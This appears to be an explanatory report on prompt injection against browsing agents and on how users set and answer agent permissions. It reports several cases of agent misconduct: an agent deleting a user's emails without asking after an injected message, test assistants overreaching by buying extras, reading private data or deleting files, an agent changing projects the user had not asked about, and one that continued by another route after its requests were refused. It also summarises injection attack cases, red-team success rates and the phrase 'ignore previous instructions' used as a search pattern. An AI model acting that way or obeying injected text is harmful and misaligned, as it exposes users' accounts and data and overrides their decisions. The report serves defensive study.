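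VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level by the eighth.

An attacker who keeps repeating one trick therefore gains less than the formula predicts. The formula is still a reasonable estimate for unrelated attacks from different people, because each new attack could be one of the few that work.

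### How often attacks appear on the web

Two groups have looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

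At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years. Many injections would also do little harm. The most common template in the study's wider dataset is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, detect automated visitors or improve a company's reputation.

Site operators placed about 81 per cent of the injections in Common Crawl. Only 220 came from users, for example in forum comments, which is how the attack on Comet worked. Another way of reading the page can also change what an agent encounters, because 5,408 of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. An agent that works only from screenshots would not see these.

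Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained it. In 5,200 trials, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved more of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. The models only had to write summaries, so the results don't show how often an agent would click or send something.

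In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of the archive, having sorted the matches with Gemini and human reviewers. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a trap that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude and looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Google found few signs of attackers using the more advanced techniques security researchers had published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

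Both searches could miss injections with unusual wording, and neither covered what an agent sees behind a login. Google notes that the archive leaves out most social media. The archive also can't include private mailboxes, where an attacker can deliver text directly to a chosen person. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand people can reach every agent that summarises one of their inboxes. The low rate of injections on public pages is therefore most relevant to a logged-out agent doing research, and is weak evidence about the risk to an agent that reads the user's mail.

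### Attack success rates in browser tests

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (August 2025) reported the first results for Claude's browser extension. Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, and new safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6 per cent to 11.2 per cent. In one attack that succeeded before the safeguards were added, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The new safeguards stopped this attack.

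They also cut the attack success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero on a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in invisible form fields or tab titles.

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the remaining 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate". The formula supports his objection, since it gives about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of ten unrelated attacks would succeed at that rate. Anthropic had run all the tests in "autonomous mode", where Claude did most things without asking, and Willison acknowledged that the company didn't recommend this mode. By default, the extension relied more on site permissions and confirmations, and the tests didn't measure how well users would handle these.

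A year later, no attack in Anthropic's original test for the extension succeeded against its newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks written by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. When these attacks reached the model, they succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 per cent against the newer Opus 5. Adding Anthropic's strongest safeguards from November 2025, about nine months earlier, reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7 per cent.

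The September test used 110 browser environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, chosen so that the model always met the attack. A program then checked whether the attack had worked. The models ran in Claude Cowork, first with safeguards off and then in Auto, which scans incoming content for injections and reviews each action:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded in Auto | Scenarios broken in Auto |
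|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

These are strong results, but no successes in 1,100 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.27 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level and if the attempts were independent. Because successes cluster by scenario, it is more cautious to count scenarios. No breaks in 110 scenarios is consistent with up to about 2.7 per cent of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

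The attacks also didn't adapt to their targets. Red-teamers developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the newer ones. In the same document, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. Its coding tests used a more persistent automated attacker, which the security company Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios and gave 200 attempts at each. With the content scan on, 2.05 per cent of its attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 12.80 per cent of its attempts, and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

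That setting is unusually favourable to an attacker, who would normally not know the user's exact task or get 200 attempts. The test also involved coding and did not include Auto's review of actions. But it shows that a rate measured with one set of attacks can increase several-fold when the attacker improves.

When a user chooses Fable 5.1, an older model may handle the request instead. This happens when a filter detects possible hacking or biology content. It happened in about 16 per cent of attempts in the browser test, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Twenty of the 21 worked against Claude Opus 4.8.

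The figure of less than 0.08 per cent on Anthropic's safety page is also for Opus 4.8 and comes from an internal test that combines attack techniques already known to work. The page doesn't give the number of attempts, so the figure can't be compared directly with the September results.

Anthropic has released newer models since that test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reported. Fable 5.2 followed in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

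Comparing companies is harder because the Gray Swan benchmark covers 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, but not browser use specifically. Attackers given up to 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 per cent against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the other models, the figure was between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic, which reports these results, left out models that had been targets in Gray Swan's recent attack competitions because the benchmark's attacks come from those competitions, which would make the comparison unfair to those models.

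OpenAI's account of its defences for Atlas describes a demanding test but gives no success rate. An automated attacker proposes an injection, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's private reasoning, which an outside attacker wouldn't see, and revises the attack. The method can find attacks that lead an agent through dozens or hundreds of steps.

### What the test results mean for each mode

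Claude Cowork scans content for injections in every permission mode, so the September figures without safeguards don't describe any mode a user can choose. In Skip, the scan remains but nothing reviews the agent's actions, so the attack success rate is presumably between the results with no safeguards and those in Auto. In Manual, the user reviews the actions, but the test didn't include users, so it can't show whether Manual is safer than Auto.

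Auto has the advantage of two different checks, a scan of what the agent reads and a reviewer for what it does. If each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. However, a well-designed attack could violate this independence assumption. For example, the scan might pass a fake message in which a colleague asks for a file, and the reviewer might then classify sending the file as part of the user's task.

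An attack success rate also doesn't measure how serious the harm would be. Anthropic says it checked every successful attack in its browser tests by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. In real use, severity also depends on which accounts the agent can reach, so logging out helps even if the agent is just as easy to fool.

### What the restrictions cost

Logged-out mode rules out many of the tasks people most want to delegate. Before the pilot, Anthropic's employees used early versions of the extension to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft email replies, handle expense reports and test new website features. Of these, only website testing could commonly be done without an account. Anthropic now promotes the extension for internal dashboards, older business systems and suppliers' portals, which also normally require a login.

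These tasks are still possible in a separate browser, but the user has to sign in again. Limits on sites reduce usefulness more when a task unexpectedly requires another site, such as when a hotel's booking page sends guests to another company's website to pay.

The developers of these products have relaxed some restrictions as their other safeguards improved. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services sites, but Claude now asks for permission instead. A user who follows Anthropic's advice to avoid sensitive sites would still give up much of what the software can do.

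Research suggests that narrower restrictions can reduce an agent's usefulness much less than logging out does. In tests, SOPGuard, SPIDES and Iqbal's INTACT reduced it modestly or not at all, although INTACT made planning much slower.

Approval prompts slow the agent down but don't reduce its access. If a task takes 40 actions and the user needs five seconds to read and answer each prompt, the user spends more than three minutes on prompts, which may be longer than doing the task alone. If the user is busy elsewhere and takes a minute to notice each prompt, the agent spends 40 minutes waiting. Approving a plan instead of each action avoids most of this delay, and so does Auto.

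Anthropic's browser tests compare models and safeguards, but not session modes. To measure the trade-off, testers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks in a logged-out browser, a separate browser with one account, and a user's everyday profile. They would then record how many tasks the agent finished and what planted attacks accomplished in each.

### Tracking a parcel and replying to the seller

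Some tasks need an account for only one step. Suppose a user ordered a lamp from a small online shop. The parcel is late, and the seller has emailed to ask whether it has arrived. The user wants to find the new delivery date and send it to the seller.

To do everything in a single logged-in task, the user opens the agent in their everyday browser and writes, "Find out where my lamp is and reply to the seller." The agent finds the shipping notice in the mailbox, follows its link to the delivery company's site and reads the date. It then returns to the mailbox and answers the seller's message. The user types one sentence and can do something else while the agent works.

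During this task, the agent may read several emails from strangers and whatever is on the tracking page. The search might also turn up a fake delivery notice, a common scam. If any of this text misdirects the agent, it could reach every account in the browser profile.

The user could instead split the work into two tasks:

1. The user copies the tracking number from the shipping notice and gives it to an agent in a browser with no accounts signed in. The agent looks up the parcel on the delivery company's site and reports that it will arrive on Thursday.
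2. The user opens the seller's message and starts a new conversation with an agent that may use only the mail site. The instruction is to draft a reply to this message saying that the lamp is due on Thursday, and to ask before sending it.

In the first task, a hostile tracking page could obtain the tracking number or give a false date, but it couldn't open the user's mailbox. Starting a new conversation for the second task keeps the page's text from the agent that handles the mail, unless the product's memory carries it over. The second agent also doesn't need to search the inbox, so it reads fewer emails from strangers.

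The split follows OpenAI's advice to Atlas users about logged-out mode and narrow instructions. OpenAI says narrow instructions make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk.

| | One logged-in task | Two separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text from others that the agent reads | Search results in the mailbox, several emails and the tracking page | The tracking page, then the seller's message |
| Accounts within reach | All those signed in within the profile | None for the lookup, then the mailbox |
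| The user's work | One request, plus any confirmations | Copying the tracking number, passing on the date and checking the reply |

The extra work might take a minute or two. That matters little for one parcel, but a shopkeeper who answers fifty such messages a day would lose most of the benefit of the agent. The split also fails if the delivery company shows the date only to customers who sign in. The user could then sign in to that one site in the separate browser, which would expose the delivery account but not the mailbox.

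The second task keeps some of the original risk because the seller's message could contain an injection, for example one telling the agent to attach an old invoice with the user's bank details. As with the tax-document email, neither logging out nor limiting the sites would help. The user's last chance to stop the leak is to notice the attachment when the agent asks for permission to send the reply.

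## Which permissions people choose and why

It's unclear how many people protect themselves by splitting a task in two, as in the late parcel example. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published no figures on how often people used Atlas's logged-out mode, which mode they choose in Claude in Chrome, or how they set site access in ChatGPT's cloud browser.

The closest evidence comes from other settings: usage data Anthropic has published from its coding agent, a survey of software practitioners about such agents, and a study that asked people what data an imaginary assistant could share. These sources help explain why people loosen or tighten permissions, but their percentages don't apply to browsing agents.

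### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when it needs help. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow,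 stuck or doing too much.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people discovering the automatic approval setting. Someone who signed up in late September had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February, when the study came out. Such heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start, and more cautious people may have stopped using the product. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

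Anthropic published further figures in August 2026, just before it changed the default to Auto. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode ignores rules this broad so that commands can't skip its review.

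### Trust and fatigue look alike

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners whether they stop checking an agent because they trust it or because they are tired of prompts, which usage data can't show. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

People gave agents more freedom both when they trusted them and when they had grown less careful. In the survey, 57.0 per cent were more willing to grant permission if experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor, and 31.8 per cent watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable. A third group of answers concerned carelessness, with 33.6 per cent saying they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then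 saw so many similar requests that "I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test the result.

People also supervise agents in ways that don't involve permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers:

- 69.2 per cent interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent as it worked.
- 52.3 per cent checked the result at the end.
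- 50.5 per cent set limits in advance, such as folders the agent may not touch.
- 40.2 per cent let the agent run with little active monitoring.

Of the participants, 70.1 per cent said they watched important or risky work more closely. These results are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views about agents.

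Checking the result afterwards suits programming better than browsing, where some actions can't be undone. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each step to be slower or different in fields where results are harder to verify.

Long tasks also discourage step-by-step approval. In a separate sample of agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. A model estimated these figures from the agents' records and tended to overstate human involvement.

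### Scope, risk and whether an action can be undone

The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were most comfortable with limited access that couldn't change anything. The percentages in this table are shares of the 107 who answered the permission questions:

| Request or situation | Effect on willingness | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
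| A controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| A clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator access to the computer | Would never grant | 56.1% |

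People who refuse to share their email with a coding agent may not refuse a browsing agent. A coding agent rarely needs a mailbox, so its user loses little by refusing. Someone who wants help with unread messages has to weigh the same risk against a real benefit.

People's willingness also depended on whether they could undo the result. One interviewee questioned every request to delete something, preferred to delete things personally, and kept backups and earlier versions in case of mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests state whether an action can be reversed and how. This would help in a browser, where the "Archive" and "Delete permanently" buttons may be next to each other.

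Practitioners sometimes granted more access than a task needed. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. Its permissions allowed those changes, but the user hadn't asked for them. Allowing an agent to use a whole website when it only needs one spreadsheet carries a similar risk.

Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, someone who stops a browsing agent from opening their mailbox might want it to look for the information elsewhere or to proceed without it.

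### What people let an assistant share

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary browsing tasks. The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and discarded two invalid sets of answers. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. For each task, they saw which data the assistant would share with which tool, and chose one of four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, or never share.

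The researchers wrote 65 tasks across eight domains, and each participant made decisions about 20 of them. In five of the 20, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. The choices varied a great deal by domain:

| Domain | "Always share" | "Never share" |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
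| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All domains | 33.8% | 10.7% |

In more than half of all decisions, participants wanted the assistant to ask again rather than give it a permanent answer. In a 113-person comparison, people who could write standing rules for an agent also mostly chose "ask" (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

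Browser makers often treat financial and medical sites alike, but these participants chose "always share" for 54.0 per cent of the data a hospital-booking tool requested and only 24.8 per cent of the data a banking tool requested. The difference doesn't make medical data safer to share, but it does suggest that people would find extra checks more annoying on medical sites than on banking sites, and might be quicker to turn them off.

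The task's domain alone was a poor predictor of what people would share. For travel tasks, participants chose "always share" 43.9 per cent of the time for a calendar, but 17.8 per cent for a cloud drive. The rate was lower for the drive because the assistant used it to fetch documents such as passport scans and visas. A permission that covers the whole drive can't separate these documents from less sensitive files.

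Older participants chose "always share" less often, people more familiar with AI tended to share more, and men and women made similar choices. Privacy concerns did not always go with less sharing. People who said they were concerned about travel chose "always share" there only 20.3 per cent of the time, compared with a general rate of 36.0 per cent. But those concerned about the social domain chose it there slightly more often than participants did overall.

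### Why people share more than a task needs

In Wu and colleagues' study, 97.0 per cent of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. They were more careful with information they recognised as sensitive, and withheld Social Security numbers in about 46 per cent of cases where the task required them. They usually agreed to share vaguer items. They shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9 per cent of cases where the task didn't need it, perhaps because they weren't sure whether it did.

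Participants overshared partly because they misjudged what a task required. Before deciding on permissions, they picked out the data they thought the assistant would need for certain tasks. They shared an item 78.2 per cent of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. A clearer explanation of what a task needs would therefore prevent only some of the oversharing.

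People became more cautious when the assistant mistakenly requested unnecessary data along with the necessary data. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0 to 78.8 per cent, and the proportion who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8 to 74.4 per cent.

People may be less careful in real use than in this study. Wu and colleagues asked participants about privacy at the start to put them on their guard, and warned them at every permission question that the assistant might request too much. Participants also weren't trying to finish an errand while answering. But their real data wasn't at stake, which may have made them more willing to share.

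### How defaults and names may steer the choice

A product's default mode can influence which permissions people use before they think about the choice. Someone who never opens the mode menu in Claude in Chrome's newer side panel stays in Auto, whether or not they would have chosen it.

No one has publicly measured how much the default mode affects which mode people use. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's earlier default pushed new users towards approving each action, but it didn't compare similar users who started with different defaults. The company changed that default on 14 August 2026, so it should be able to tell from its records how many people used each mode before and after. It couldn't tell from those records whether people who stayed in Auto preferred it or never noticed the alternatives.

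Not everyone kept the old default of manual approval, since a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses prompts. Manual approval interrupts people often, which gives them a reason to switch. Auto mode interrupts them much less, so more of them may leave it on.

Anthropic's new names for the modes may also affect which one people choose. "Ask before acting" described what Claude would do, but its replacement, "Manually approve", describes work for the user, which may make the cautious mode less appealing. "Skip all approvals" makes it clearer than "Act without asking" did that the user is giving up a safeguard. Both changes could move people towards "Automatically approve", which sounds like the sensible compromise between the two.

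This is an inference from the wording, and Anthropic hasn't published a test of it. Researchers could test it by showing the old names to some new users and the new names to others, with the same default, and comparing what they choose. They could also check whether people think "Automatically approve" means that Claude approves everything, when it actually blocks some actions.

The order of options could similarly affect which permission people choose. Anthropic's guide to the newer panel lists "Allow all for this website" before "Allow this time only". For websites where Claude needs approval for every action, the guide lists permission for a single action first and calls it the safest option. If people tend to take the first acceptable option, they would grant more standing permissions with the newer panel.

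Usage limits may also influence the choice. Auto uses more of a Claude in Chrome subscriber's limit than the other two modes because a model has to review the actions. A subscriber close to the limit therefore has a reason to leave Auto, and switching to Skip saves usage and time. In Claude Code, Anthropic removed the charge for this review on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans when it announced the new default.

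### Predicting what the user would allow

If people tire of making these choices, software could learn from their earlier decisions and make some for them. Wu and colleagues used their study to build a system that predicts users' choices. It gives a language model the user's past decisions and a short description of them, including age group and attitude to privacy. It also adds suggestions drawn from people who made similar choices.

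The predictor matched the participants' own answers 85.1 per cent of the time. About 69 per cent of the answers in the test were "always share", so a program that approved everything would have been right that often. With no record of the user's past decisions, the predictor's accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than approving everything. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7 per cent.

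The predictor would also have shared 15.2 per cent of the items that participants had said never to share, a more serious kind of error that overall accuracy does not show separately. When it answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but it covered just 25.9 per cent of requests, leaving the user to decide about 74 out of every 100.

The test also excluded every decision where the participant had answered "ask me next time". These were more than half of the choices in the study, and presumably the ones where people felt the answer depended on the situation. The results therefore measure only how well the predictor handles questions that people were willing to answer permanently.

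The predictor did worst on payment details, where a browsing agent would most need it. Its accuracy there was only 59.1 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for hobbies and interests, and it refused 87.5 per cent of the payment requests that participants would have allowed. A shopping agent that relied on it would often stop at the checkout. The predictor also did poorly for people whose choices varied between domains. It was right only 49.0 per cent of the time for one participant, who readily shared data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but usually refused for finance, shopping and social ones.

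*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested language models on permissions for smartphone apps. The models matched the majority's decision on up to 86 per cent of tasks. Agreement with the majority is useful for choosing a default, but it doesn't help a person with unusual preferences.

Salerno and colleagues warn that a system learning from everyday use shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A predictor trained on a tired user's clicks would learn to approve requests the user never really considered, and the user would then see fewer requests that might prompt second thoughts.

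### Turning one decision into a rule

A simpler approach is to turn a single decision into a broader rule. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. They tested six permission assistants, one of which took this approach, in three scenarios with software simulating three kinds of user. According to Yan, a rule that suited one case could fail to fit a later one.

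A hypothetical errand shows why. Suppose a user lets a browsing agent give their home address to a furniture shop that is delivering a table. Several rules fit this decision equally well:

- Share the address with this shop.
- Share the address with any shop.
- Share the address whenever someone needs it for a delivery.

The next day, a stranger selling a second-hand lamp asks for the address to work out the postage. The first two rules wouldn't cover the request unless the agent counted the stranger as a shop, but under the third the agent would share the address immediately. The user's original answer doesn't show which rule they meant. A cautious system could adopt the narrowest rule, but it would have to ask again at every new shop.

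An "always allow" permission for a website extends to other actions in the same way. Someone who clicks it while the agent is reading a forum may also have allowed the agent to post there.

Some decisions depend on facts that aren't in any record of past choices. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell.

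In the tests, user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could make the decisions less demanding. None of the six assistants did best in every situation. Because the users were simulated, the tests show how each design performs given certain responses, but not how often real people would give them.

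## What people approve when the agent asks

Asking for confirmation protects people only if they give the right answer, and they may approve something they would have ruled out beforehand. Yan tested people's answers in August 2026 with 113 participants who had no professional software background, using everyday tasks involving email, travel and shopping.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

Participants supervised an AI assistant through one scripted day. It sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Each action had a plain description that included the amount, recipient or data involved.

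Three groups used different permission designs:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had automatic review, in which a model allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first wrote their own rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

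| Design | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 39.6% (97 of 245) | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review. The first difference remained statistically reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but the second did not. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

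The figure for automatic review doesn't measure how well the model spotted overreach, because the model passed every case to the user. Users approved 46.1 per cent of these cases.

The study has other limits. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. The assistant overreached without any attacker involved, so the results don't show how people would respond to a request designed to deceive them. Assignment was only partly random because Yan added 19 people to the rules group at the end to bring it closer in size to the others. But among the 94 participants from the randomised stage, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

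### Why "ask" only postpones the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent is in the middle of a task and has just proposed something that may sound helpful. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 cases went ahead under "allow" rules, so about 90 per cent of the overreach that happened in this group had a person's explicit approval.

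This table shows how often people approved each action when the assistant asked:

| Overreach | Approval of every action | Automatic review | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
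| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The user hadn't asked for a call to the airport, but many people would be glad of one. With the call excluded, people who were asked to approve every action still allowed 32 per cent of the overreach, and people with their own rules allowed 61 per cent of the overreach they saw.

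Part of the gap comes from who received the prompts. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see a request to read their messages, so the most cautious people are missing from the last column. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if we count every action blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal, 60 per cent of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group that approved everything. Yan's data can't show why, but people who had already set rules may have felt they had already made the important decisions.

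People had a good reason to choose "ask" for most categories, because each rule covered both wanted and unwanted actions. The "delete" rule, for instance, applied to an obvious promotional email as well as the old timesheet, and choosing "never" would have interfered with the task. In the private information category, however, both actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would not have interfered. Participants didn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

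Some people approved things they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages to fill in details. In the rules group, 56 later prompts matched a question that the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered in the particular case, or they may have simply given in. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

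Yan suggests showing people examples of the approval requests an "ask" rule will produce, then offering narrower rules based on how they answer later requests. For example, if someone repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow those without asking and keep asking about messages to everyone else. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel.

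### Approval rates in deployed agents

People using Claude Code approve almost all of its permission prompts. Anthropic put the share at 93 per cent in March 2026 and 97 per cent in August, and doesn't explain the difference. No company appears to have published a comparable figure for a browsing agent. The coding tool Cursor reports that about 7 per cent of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption, but that figure doesn't measure what people decide when interrupted.

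An approval rate means little without a count of the requests that should have been denied, so a rate of 97 per cent could be right even though it sounds careless. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would deny those 10 and approve 99 per cent. A reviewer who denied 30 requests at random would approve 97 per cent and probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they can be demanding when they have something substantial to judge. However, they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they think it is unsafe.

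The stronger evidence comes from the experiment with paid testers, which replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make automatic review the default.

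*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tried to distinguish trust from fatigue in people's reviews of code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of the code and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments. They might have learned that the code was usually good, been overwhelmed by a growing backlog, or fallen into a habit of approving. The study favours habit, because reviewers who had only become more trusting should still inspect the code as closely, but it can't rule out that some of the reduced effort was reasonable.

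Even people who read the prompts can approve something harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt might show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. A browsing agent's request to click "Continue" can be just as uninformative. Because the study collected only cases that ended in damage, it can't show how often such prompts lead to it.

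### Earlier permission screens and browser warnings

Researchers found similar problems before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of Android by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested during installation.

People heed browser warnings more often. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, which contradicts the common belief that everyone ignores security warnings.

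People continued past 70.2 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that people may have been ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome may have been annoying them with invalid ones. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Code's 97 per cent.

Phishing warnings are only partly comparable to a browsing agent's prompts. A browser shows a phishing warning because it has found a specific reason for concern, whereas an agent in a manual mode frequently asks about ordinary steps. The agent's prompts are probably closer to Android's permission screens, which appeared whether or not anything was wrong.

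### Four ways to misuse permissions

People can weaken their own protection at several points, and researchers have studied some of these much more than others:

| Misuse | Example with a browsing agent | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving without reading | Allowing the agent to share a document without checking who will receive it | Experiments and surveys about coding agents |
| Granting lasting access for one task | Choosing "always allow" for a forum in order to post once | Usage figures for a coding agent |
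| Using a logged-in session where none is needed | Comparing shoe prices in the everyday browser profile | Apparently none |
| Trusting a site that carries strangers' text | Always allowing a webmail site because its owner is reputable | Apparently none on which sites people trust |

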